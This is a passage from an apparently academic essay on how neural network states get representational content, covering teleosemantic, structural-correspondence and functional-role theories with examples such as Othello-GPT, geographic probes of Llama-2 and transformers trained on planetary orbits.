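Looking at how a state is used can make its content too specific. Eating an infected fly did no frog any good, so perhaps the firing represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of producing states that match such a specific condition only if information about that condition reached the eye, and none does. Her answer brings the producer's abilities back into a theory that seemed to rest on the consumer's needs. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, sees a persistent tension in theories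 that look to the past, between giving states determinate contents and leaving room for error. Neander's theory, for example, gives the frog's state a definite content by staying close to what the cell detects, but it then implies that the frog makes no mistake in responding to a pellet, which had seemed the clearest case of error.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

Frogs inherit their wiring from ancestors that reproduced. Neural networks don't, so Neander's definition of function for organs, which refers to genes and reproductive success, doesn't apply to them. But most teleosemantic theorists also allow functions to come from learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying, only a process that retains some items and not others because of their effects, as may happen among connections in a developing brain.

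A definition of function can also be too broad. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that an item has a function if it is there because of what it does. Shea points out that this gives a function to a small rock that stays in place on a river bed by holding up a larger rock, and to a leaking gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. So the fact that a network's weights persist because of some effect they have isn't enough to give them a function. Shea excludes the rock and the hose by listing the processes that can give something a function, which include learning from feedback.

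Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, is learning from feedback. It compares the network's answers with the labels and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. It then computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

$$\mathbf{w}_{t+1}=\mathbf{w}_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\mathbf{w}_t)$$

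Here $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the list of weights at step $t$, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

One could object that training is more like sculpting than selection. It adjusts one network instead of choosing among rivals, and each adjustment depends on what would happen if the weights were different. Shea rejects basing functions on what would happen, because too many outcomes would be beneficial in some circumstances or other.

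The objection is weaker if the variants are tendencies within the network instead of whole networks. Before training, a network's random weights already give it many faint tendencies. One part responds slightly more to large four-legged outlines, another to grass, another to brightness. Gradient descent strengthens the tendencies that reduce the loss and weakens those that increase it, which is differential retention of the kind Garson describes. The tendencies carry over from each step to the next in slightly altered weights.

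Gradient descent also builds tendencies that were not there at the start. A step first creates a tendency because of a calculation, before the tendency has been useful, so it has no history of success and therefore no etiological function. It gains a function if later steps keep it because of its actual results. This selection continues after the loss has stopped falling. Each step normally uses a small random sample of the data, which introduces random changes to the weights, and later steps move useful weights back. Natural selection similarly keeps removing harmful mutations after a trait has spread through a whole population.

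Training differs from evolution in that mutations, unlike gradient steps, arise regardless of their usefulness. This difference does not stop training from giving states functions, because functions depend on why variants persist rather than how they arise. Shea reaches the same conclusion, arguing that training replaces configurations of weights that tend to produce incorrect behaviour and stabilises those that produce correct behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also describe training as selection pressure on internal states. They apply the idea to language models, where it is much less clear that the pressure favours states about the world.

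### How credit reaches one direction

Training adjusts all the weights together, so it may seem impossible to say that it preserved any one direction for a reason. The arithmetic shows that each direction does receive a separate share of the credit. Take a layer that multiplies its input $\mathbf{x}$ by a table of weights $W$, and a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1 in that layer's activation space. The position of the activation along the direction is $\mathbf{d}^{\top}W\mathbf{x}$, so the weights that determine this position are $W^{\top}\mathbf{d}$. If $\mathbf{g}$ records how the loss on one picture would change with the layer's activation, a training step on that picture changes those weights by

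$$\Delta(W^{\top}\mathbf{d})=-\eta\,(\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{x}$$

The number $\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$ is the direction's credit or blame. Suppose that on a picture of a horse it is −0.4 for a direction that responds to four-legged outlines. A slightly larger activation along that direction would then reduce the loss, so the step changes the weights to make the same picture produce a larger one. If the number is 0 for a perpendicular direction that responds to brightness, the step does not change the layer's response along that direction.

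However, credit alone doesn't identify the vehicle. A direction halfway between outline and brightness would receive −0.28, about 71% of the credit, because it overlaps with the outline direction. To say that training preserved the outline direction and not the mixture, we have to look at what later layers read. Those layers also determine $\mathbf{g}$, and they are changing too, so a direction's credit depends on the rest of the network, just as a gene's effects depend on the other genes.

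Assigning functions to parts of a network is less of a problem for Shea than for Millikan or Neander. They need a function for the part that produces a state or for the part that uses it. Shea needs one only for the output of the whole system, and then asks what each internal state contributes to that output.

### A small image classifier

Shea applies the theory to ALCOVE, a small network that takes in features of objects, such as size and brightness. In his example, the network has learned to sort objects into box A and box B, and each unit in its middle layer responds mainly to one particular object. When such a unit is active, it is more likely that certain features are present, that this particular object is present, that the object belongs to category A, and that it will end up in box A. Shea concludes that the unit represents the particular object, because the network gets from features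 to category by first recognising the object. If the unit represented only the category, the explanation would leave out that step.

Shea also offers a practical test, which is to look for the correlation that would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger and most harm it if it were weaker. The test is fallible. In ALCOVE, it cannot distinguish between the particular object and its category, because confusing two objects of the same category does not harm performance.

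This test does help with the horse unit. Suppose the unit alone decides whether the network answers "horse". It now causes 90 mistakes. It would cause none if it correlated perfectly with horses, but 100 if it correlated perfectly with "horse or cow at night", because it would then fire on all 100 cows. So the disjunction is the worse candidate on this test, even though it had the higher mutual information. On Neander's theory, if the unit responds to large four-legged outlines, it represents those outlines. Cows at night have them too, so the mistake lies in the step from outline to "horse".

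Shea's account of learning can settle the earlier worry, at least for classifiers, that content depends on the intentions of the people who chose the labels. On Millikan's account, a learning mechanism can pass functions on to what it produces, and Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every theory of selected functions needs such derived functions. But a neural network's learning mechanism is itself an engineer's tool, so the functions it passes on seem to depend on the engineer's purposes. Shea instead takes learning to confer functions directly. If someone learns to press a key because it earns money, the money explains the habit, and why money motivates people is a separate question.

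The engineers' intentions and the training signal can set different standards for what a unit should detect. If the labellers mistook every donkey for a horse, training would preserve a unit that fired on donkeys, whatever the engineers wanted. The training signal therefore supplies a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but that standard includes any errors in the signal.

The state's content may also not include horses. Shea's network puts objects into boxes, so its success involves those objects, whereas a classifier that trains on stored photographs succeeds when its answer matches a label. Horses are part of the explanation for that success because they were photographed and labellers recognised them. If the labels are accurate, horses explain why one pattern of answers succeeded across so many different photographs, which is a good reason to include them in the content.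 If the labels contain systematic mistakes, "what the labellers call a horse" explains the success better.

### By-products of training

A network's activations carry a great deal of information that training did not select them to carry. The brightness direction is an example. Random weights already made the layer's activation vary with brightness, and if brightness never affected the loss, training did not select for or against that variation. A probe could read brightness from the classifier before training as well as after. On a teleosemantic theory, the direction carries information about brightness but does not represent it.

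A state can go unused in one task without being a by-product. Shea discusses an experiment in which monkeys watched moving red and green dots and had to report either the main colour or the main direction of motion, depending on a cue. On motion trials, activity in the prefrontal cortex still carried information about colour, though it had little or no effect on the choice. The colour information was not a by-product, because the monkeys needed it on the colour trials. To show that a classifier's brightness direction is a by-product, researchers would have to check that the classifier does not use it in any task that contributed to its training. They could also train a second network on pictures that all had the same brightness. If the direction still responded to brightness when they later varied it, its usefulness in training could not explain the response.

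A state that training did preserve can also carry information as a by-product. Most photographs of horses show the outdoors, so the horse unit carries information about whether a picture shows an outdoor scene. Deleting the unit would damage the classifier, which proves that the unit matters but not that its link with the outdoors does. By Shea's test, the outdoor information is a by-product, like the sound of the heart, because strengthening the unit's link with horses would remove mistakes, whereas making it fire on every outdoor scene would add them.

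Suppose that nearly all the horses in the training pictures stood on grass, and that a unit responding to grass pushed the network towards "horse". Unlike a by-product, this shortcut was preserved by training because it carried information about grass. On Neander's theory, the unit represents grass. On Shea's, what it represents depends on the rest of the network. If later layers combine grass with outline and colour, the unit probably represents grass, just as human vision represents an insect's size and shape on the way to recognising a fly. If the unit determines the classification by itself, it is more like an imagined rainforest frog that finds pools to spawn in by looking for pitcher plants. Shea holds that this frog represents water, because its spawning succeeds wherever there is a suitable pool. The unit would likewise represent a horse. When the classifier fails to recognise a horse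 on a beach, the inactive unit is therefore right about the grass in the first network but wrong about the horse in the second.

By-products become easier to mistake for representations as networks grow. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more possible spurious correlations between their activations and outside properties. A researcher who searches a large enough network for a direction that matches some property may well find one that training never preserved for that match. Saved copies from different stages of training can help, because they show whether the match was there from the start and whether it grew as the network began to use it.

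## Internal structure that mirrors the structure of the world

The theories so far give content to one state at a time, as when a unit represents horses or a cell represents flies. A paper map, by contrast, is useful because its dots have the same arrangement as the cities, and nothing about a single dot makes it stand for Paris. Some philosophers think that a group of internal states can likewise represent a group of things, partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Claims that a language model contains a map of the world or a picture of a game board seem to rely on this idea.

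### A map of three cities

Suppose a network has activations $a$, $b$ and $c$ when it processes the names London, Paris and Rome. In activation space, $a$ is 3.4 units from $b$, $b$ is 11.1 units from $c$, and $a$ is 14.3 units from $c$. The distances between the cities, in the same order, are about 340, 1,110 and 1,430 km, so one unit corresponds to 100 km.

More generally, a structural correspondence is a mapping $f$ from internal states to outside things that preserves a relation. For any two states $v$ and $w$,

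$$R(v,w)\iff S(f(v),f(w))$$

In the example, $f$ maps $a$ to London, $b$ to Paris and $c$ to Rome. $R$ could be "less than 5 units apart" and $S$ "less than 500 km apart". Iwan Williams (2025) stresses in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the two relations need not be of the same type. For example, distances in activation space could mirror differences between colours or intervals between dates.

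A map can be wrong by a little or a lot. If $b$ were 6 units from $a$, the network would represent Paris as about 260 km too far from London. This is an error only if something besides the arrangement of the points makes $b$ represent Paris. If $b$ stood for whatever the best-fitting mapping assigned to it, it would stand for some other place at the right distances from London and Rome, and there would be no error. The disjunction problem arose in the same way, when choosing the best-fitting content made the horse unit's mistakes count as correct firings.

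### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. We can pair the same three activations with any three objects, such as a teapot, a comet and a shoe, in any order. We can then define a relation that holds between two of the objects just when the activations paired with them are less than 5 units apart. The pairing preserves this relation by definition. We can do the same for any set of states, provided the world contains enough things to pair with them. So if we know only that some states share a structure with something in the world, we know almost nothing about what they represent.

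One could require the outside relation to be a real one, like distance, rather than one invented to fit. This would exclude the teapot but not coincidental matches. Williams imagines a frog whose neural activity happens to mirror the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Distance is a real relation, but the frog doesn't represent the asteroids.

Most defenders of the view therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence, and Williams divides this requirement into two parts. First, later processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among the states. In an example from Shea, neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their colours might happen to mirror something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to the colours. Second, the system must do better at some task when the correspondence is closer. The frog's correspondence with the asteroids fails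 this test because it has nothing to do with catching flies.

### Place cells

A rat's sense of place is the standard example of an exploited correspondence. Each place cell in the rat's hippocampus fires mainly when the rat is in one location. Cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly, so they tend to be active together. The strength of the links between cells therefore mirrors how close the locations are to each other.

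According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can plan a route while the animal stands still by following strong links in this network from the cell for its present location to the cell for its goal. If these models are right, the rat's success depends on the correspondence between the links and the maze. If someone puts up a wall between two neighbouring places but the link between their cells stays strong, the rat will plan a route through the wall. It then fails to reach the food because its links misrepresent the maze.

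Place cells also avoid the problem of which state stands for which place. Each cell is connected with a location because it ordinarily fires when the rat is there, as a tracking account would predict. The links between cells add information about how the places fit together, which no single cell could supply.

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, list four conditions that are together enough for this type of representation, though they allow that other things may represent without meeting them. The internal structure must correspond to something relevant to the task and guide behaviour through that correspondence, and the system must be able to use the structure "offline" and detect a mismatch. The last condition is awkward for language models because a model with frozen weights can correct itself only within the text it is currently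 processing, whereas a rat that runs into a wall can change its internal links.

### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have found many correspondences between language models and the world. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues studied colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. As Williams describes the study, they gave each model prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive, and recorded its activations. They then compared the activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system where colours that people see as similar are close together. Two methods of comparison showed a modest but statistically significant match. A model's activation for "violet" tended to be closer to its activations for similar colours than to those for very different ones.

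Gurnee and Tegmark soon reported much closer matches for places and dates. They took models of the Llama-2 family that were already trained, gave them names, and recorded the activation over the last token of each name. From these activations $\mathbf{x}$ they trained a linear probe to predict a place's latitude and longitude:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$$

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on names left out of its training data. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe predicts, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 on coordinates, from a dataset of 39,585 places worldwide, and 0.79 to 0.84 on year of death, from a dataset of 37,539 historical figures. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

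In these studies, words link the network's internal states to things in the world. The activation over "Paris" counts as the point for Paris because people use that name for that city. The mapping between place cells and locations doesn't depend on words.

### The Othello board

Li and colleagues looked for a correspondence in a much smaller world, the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 25 million parameters, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

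Their probes could nevertheless recover the state of every square from the model's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the probes decoded a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board instead of the actual one. To get a strong effect, they edited the activation at the latest move in several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also worked, though less well, and infers that the model builds up its representation of the board gradually across its layers.

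Li and colleagues thought that a linear probe could not read the board, but Nanda and colleagues found that it could if it sorted discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This fits the rules, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on their colours. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear code for which discs had just changed sides. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

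The result extends to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the seven models learned very similar board features. If researchers can find this mapping without labels, the arrangement of the features must contain much of the information about which feature corresponds to which part of the board.

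### Accurate prediction without the underlying law

A network may predict its data very well without mirroring whatever produces the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, turned the planets' positions into sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

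By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and on the distance between them:

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

If the model had learned this law, it should need only a little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. The same program found the correct law every time when it was applied to a simple method that had direct access to the planets' masses, positions and velocities.

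In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so before training the model had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe could recover positions from the tokens' vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A model that represents positions this inaccurately can hardly compute accurate distances, let alone forces.

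Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

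The task itself helps to explain this. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is roughly

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{r}_{t-1}+\mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. A model that sees only $\mathbf{r}_t$ and $\mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ has to compute something close to the last term, whereas one that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The second method even gave better predictions over long periods.

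A network can therefore predict accurately without mirroring the law behind its data, and it may still mirror something real. An ellipse is as much a part of a planet's motion as the force is. Which structure the network mirrors depends on what its task and inputs make useful. However, Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they haven't shown that their models use either structure.

### When the correspondence may be with language

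Williams's main worry about language models is that text also has structure. People mention Paris and Lyon together more often than Paris and Osaka, so a network could mirror the way place names occur in text, and this pattern in turn mirrors geography. The network would then correspond to geography automatically, because two structural correspondences always combine into a third. If $f$ takes states to words and $g$ takes words to places, and if $T$ is a relation among words, then

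$$R(v,w)\iff T(f(v),f(w))\iff S(g(f(v)),g(f(w)))$$

A probe for latitude would succeed in either case. The question is which correspondence the model exploits.

Unlike a rat, which has to get to food, a model that only reads and writes text seems to have no task for which it needs the places themselves. Williams, like Shea, uses training to decide what counts as success, and concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still completed "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would succeed at its task, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Williams thinks that later training on human ratings can make truth part of the task.

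Williams answers that a model may still use a correspondence with the world to produce probable text. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the real capital and adjust its answer. Or it might go straight from "Poland" to "Warsaw" because the words often occur together. The fact that a model deals only in text doesn't settle which mechanism it uses, so Williams proposes an experiment. Researchers would adjust the model's activations to fit geography more closely, then to fit the statistics of text more closely, and see which change improves its predictions more. The experiment is possible because the two structures sometimes differ. Australia's capital is Canberra, for example, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney".

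Two experiments come close to this. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that changes a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to other countries' activations, "China" moved towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams takes this as some evidence that models are causally sensitive to relations between activations. But the result doesn't show whether the vector mirrors the relation between countries and capitals or the relation between their names.

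Chen and colleagues trained probes for latitude and longitude on two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then intervened on the models' map of places by pushing each city's activation away from the value that matched its true coordinates. This made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing activations towards the matching value made them slightly better. Williams objects that these models had only pre-training, so Chen and colleagues should have scored the answers on how probable they were as text, not on whether they were true. Williams also notes that they didn't try the rival intervention, on the statistics of text.

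### The map of places

Two studies from 2026 show how much of the map could come from text statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied simple models that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each occurs, such a model learns approximately from

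$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

This is above zero when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. For two months, Karkada and colleagues found that it depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. The table of values for all twelve months therefore has the same row over and over, shifted one place each time. Sine and cosine waves are the main patterns in any table like this, and these models keep the main patterns. The two leading coordinates of month number $m$ are then proportional to

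$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

which puts the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the circle in these simple models and in large language models. The same reasoning explains why a linear probe can read latitude and longitude from word vectors.

The circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, provided the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. Their explanation is that the time of year affects how often many other words occur, so each month's name still appears near its usual words, such as words about winter for "January". The structure of the text therefore has a cause in the world, so the resemblance between a model's circle of months and the real calendar is not a coincidence. But this doesn't show whether the model uses the structure of the text or that of the calendar.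 Questions such as "What is five months after November?" are a better test, because answering them correctly depends on the order of the months. Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that models could use the circle to answer them.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this line of thought to Gurnee and Tegmark's data. He trained the same kind of linear probe on fixed word vectors computed from a large body of text, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. He also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. These vectors distinguish places that share a name, even though no network processes the name in context. The table shows the results for held-out places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector. The third column shows how well the predictions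 order places within the same country, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
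| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Fixed vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B on dates, and they recover most of what it gets right about places. Knowing only which country each place is in is also enough for a high score, since always guessing the country's average coordinates would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Words associated with a place can easily reveal its country or region. Barenholtz found that the vectors of eastern places tend to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while those of western places tend to be closer to the names of American universities.

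Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each continent in turn. For both the language models and the word vectors, the predictions for the missing continent were worse than guessing the average. This is evidence against Llama-2-7B having a single map with straight axes, since a probe trained on four continents of such a map should also work on the fifth. Some continents are a harsh test because they lie beyond the range of the others, but Africa mostly lies within it. Even so, half of the Llama probe's predictions for African places were off by more than 19 degrees of latitude, compared with 3 degrees when the probe had seen places from every continent.

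Llama-2-7B's activations contain some geographic information finer than country. When Barenholtz removed everything in them that a linear method could predict from a place's country, a new probe could still partly order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. This remainder is the best candidate for a real map, but Barenholtz points out that it could come from richer word associations than fixed vectors capture. He also tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B.

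So Llama-2's internal map of places does correspond to geography, but nobody has shown that the model uses the map's match with geography rather than its match with text. Researchers could use the Wikipedia2Vec vectors to make the comparison missing from Chen and colleagues' experiment. For places where these vectors and the true coordinates disagree, they could push the model's activations towards each in turn and see which improves its predictions of text more.

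### Whether Othello-GPT exploits the board

Othello-GPT does better on Williams's two tests. The edits show that its predictions are causally sensitive to the internal board. The board is also relevant to success, because the positions of the discs determine which moves are legal. Statistics about moves don't easily explain the results of the edits, because the list of moves stayed the same while the predictions changed to fit a board that those moves had not produced.

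The remaining rival explanation is that a model trained only to predict the next move may not distinguish between boards that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this. They created small tasks in which each board had a random label, 0 or 1, and trained models on 100 examples from each task. A model that relies on the state of the board should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no such training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model's score for telling boards apart was only 0.46 when the boards allowed the same next moves, compared with 0.63 when the next moves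 differed.

Vafa and colleagues also trained models to output the whole board. When the output was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the true board. Yet training on Othello does give a model information about the board that is useful for other tasks. When the new task was to say whether black or white had more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training.

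These results are compatible with the edits, because Othello-GPT can use an internal board to predict moves and still rely on something else when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples. But the results narrow what the internal board represents. Shea's test is which correlation matters to success, and a closer match between the internal board and the real one would improve the model's predictions only if it was on squares that affect the legal moves. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents the parts of the board that affect the next move, but it is weaker for the board as a whole.

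Researchers can also separate the board from the list of moves by changing the rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains transformers on several variants of the game where the same moves lead to different boards. States that mirror the board must therefore differ between variants even when the moves are the same, whereas states that mirror only the moves would not.

Success with Othello doesn't automatically carry over to geography. The board position determines which moves are legal, so a model that stops tracking it soon predicts illegal moves. A city's location only loosely constrains what people write about it, and word associations may be enough to predict most of that text.

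## Content from a state's role in the system

The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board were informative because they changed which moves the model predicted. Tracking accounts treat such effects as evidence of which relation between a state and the world gives the state its content. On a functional-role account, a state's causes and effects themselves give it content. Some functional-role accounts base content on the state's part in reasoning, and others on what it contributes to an ability of the whole system.

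### Roles in reasoning

In conceptual-role semantics, the version that concerns reasoning, a representation's meaning is the part it plays in an agent's perception, thought and decisions (Block 1997, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*). This role includes what the representation would do in other circumstances, but not effects unrelated to meaning. For example, if happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect is not part of their meaning.

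In a simple case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept of a vixen means being prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. Whole thoughts then get their contents from the concepts in them. Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, points out that the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has no obvious use in your thinking, but you can still understand it because you use its concepts elsewhere.

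The view suits terms that people can only learn together. Block's example is Newtonian mechanics, where nobody can define "force" without using "mass" or an equally technical term, so students learn the terms by solving problems with them. Similarly, to understand the old theory of phlogiston, a modern chemist has to learn how its supporters reasoned.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the idea to language models, using the example of a postage stamp. Stamps could be made of glass, too small to see or larger than a house, and we would still recognise them, because we know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery, so a model that has learned how these go together has acquired part of the meaning of "postage stamp". Piantadosi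 and Hill conclude that we have to work out what a model's states mean by examining how they relate to one another, and that we can't determine this from its training data and architecture. Teleosemantics implies that training does matter, since it holds that a state's history determines what the state means.

Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach these roles because human thought produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. The comparison looks less reassuring now that Vafa and colleagues' transformer has predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. A model could likewise predict what people write without reasoning as they do. There is some direct evidence, though, that models learn more than how to predict text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language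 prediction* (2025) used a "reverse dictionary" task, in which a model gets a definition and must supply the word, and found that the relations among the resulting internal states approximate those among human concepts.

### Contributions to a capacity

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a notion of function that does not depend on a part's history. A part's function is whatever it can do that helps explain something the larger system can do. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the circulatory system delivers oxygen, and this would be true even if the heart had arisen by accident.

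Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, uses Cummins functions to define representation in the brain. Suppose that $A$ is an explanation of some capacity of a system. Relative to $A$, a component $x$ represents $X$ if two conditions hold:

1. $x$ is capable of tracking $X$.
2. $A$ adequately explains the system's capacity, partly by citing $x$'s ability to track $X$.

This definition still relies on tracking, but which tracking counts depends on what a part contributes now rather than on its past. *Representation in large language models* (2025) combines similar conditions for language models. A state must carry information that the system can exploit, and it must play a causal role in the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

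Hacohen's example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we move our heads. Nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that varies with the speed of the head, and the brain uses this signal to turn the eyes the other way. The firing also correlates with the speed of the fluid in the inner ear and the bending of tiny hair cells, which the reflex also depends on. Hacohen says that the fibres represent head speed because scientists explain the reflex in terms of head speed. The definition therefore relies on scientists' choice of explanation to pick out one link in a long causal chain. The same choice arises for a language model, where researchers could describe a state as tracking dogs or as tracking text about dogs.

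### A "dog" state with one link missing

Imagine that researchers find a direction in a language model with these causes and effects:

- **What activates it:** the words "dog" and "puppy", the names of breeds, and passages such as "it barked and fetched the stick".
- **What it makes the model infer:** it activates the states for "animal" and "four legs" and suppresses the one for "cat".
- **What it makes the model say:** it makes words such as "leash" and "vet" more probable, and leads the model to answer yes when someone asks whether Rex can bark.

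Researchers can now remove individual links between a model's internal states. If the state for "dog" stops activating "animal", the model can still write a story about walking Rex on a leash, but it may no longer be able to infer that Rex needs to breathe. Either the state still means "dog" and the model has lost a fact about dogs, or it now means something like "barking thing on a leash", which could include a toy robot. According to conceptual-role semantics, the meaning has changed if being an animal is essential to the concept of a dog, as being a mammal is to the concept of a vixen.

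| Link cut | Content from conceptual role | Content from Cummins function | Content from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Puppy" no longer activates the state | Dog, unless every link is essential | Dog | Dog |
| The state no longer activates "animal" | Dog only if this link is inessential | Dog in explaining pet stories, but not in explaining answers about biology | Dog |
| No later layer reads the state | None | None | Dog |
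| No text activates the state | Dog, if its effects on reasoning are enough | None, because it can't track anything | Dog |

The last column assumes that training preserved the state because it tracked dogs. Cutting a link afterwards doesn't change that history. Cutting the links to later layers leaves the state's own activation unchanged, so a probe for dogs would score as well as before. In the last row, the probe would find nothing, but a researcher who set the state by hand could still make the model reason about dogs.

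### Logic, fiction and goals

Nothing in the environment is an "and" or a "not" for a state to track. Harman and Block instead identify "and" by the inferences it allows:

$$\frac{P\qquad Q}{P\text{ and }Q}\qquad\qquad\frac{P\text{ and }Q}{P}\qquad\qquad\frac{P\text{ and }Q}{Q}$$

Under Harman's rule for "not", the negation of a thought must be inconsistent with that thought and must be implied by anything else obviously inconsistent with it. The second condition is needed because "the ball is green" is inconsistent with "the ball is red" but isn't its negation. "The ball is blue" is also inconsistent with "the ball is red", and it implies that the ball is not red but not that the ball is green. "The ball is not red" therefore meets the second condition, and "the ball is green" doesn't. Even critics treat logical words as the best case for conceptual roles. For example, *The Outputs of Large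 Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) grants, for the sake of argument, that a model's inputs and outputs conform to the rules for "and".

Roles also help explain how a state can represent something that doesn't exist. "Santa is present" is always false, so no state carries information about it, but a Santa state could still activate the states for reindeer and chimneys, which a Tooth Fairy state would not. Piantadosi and Hill observe that we can reason about the King of San Francisco, and even guess where he would live, although no such person exists.

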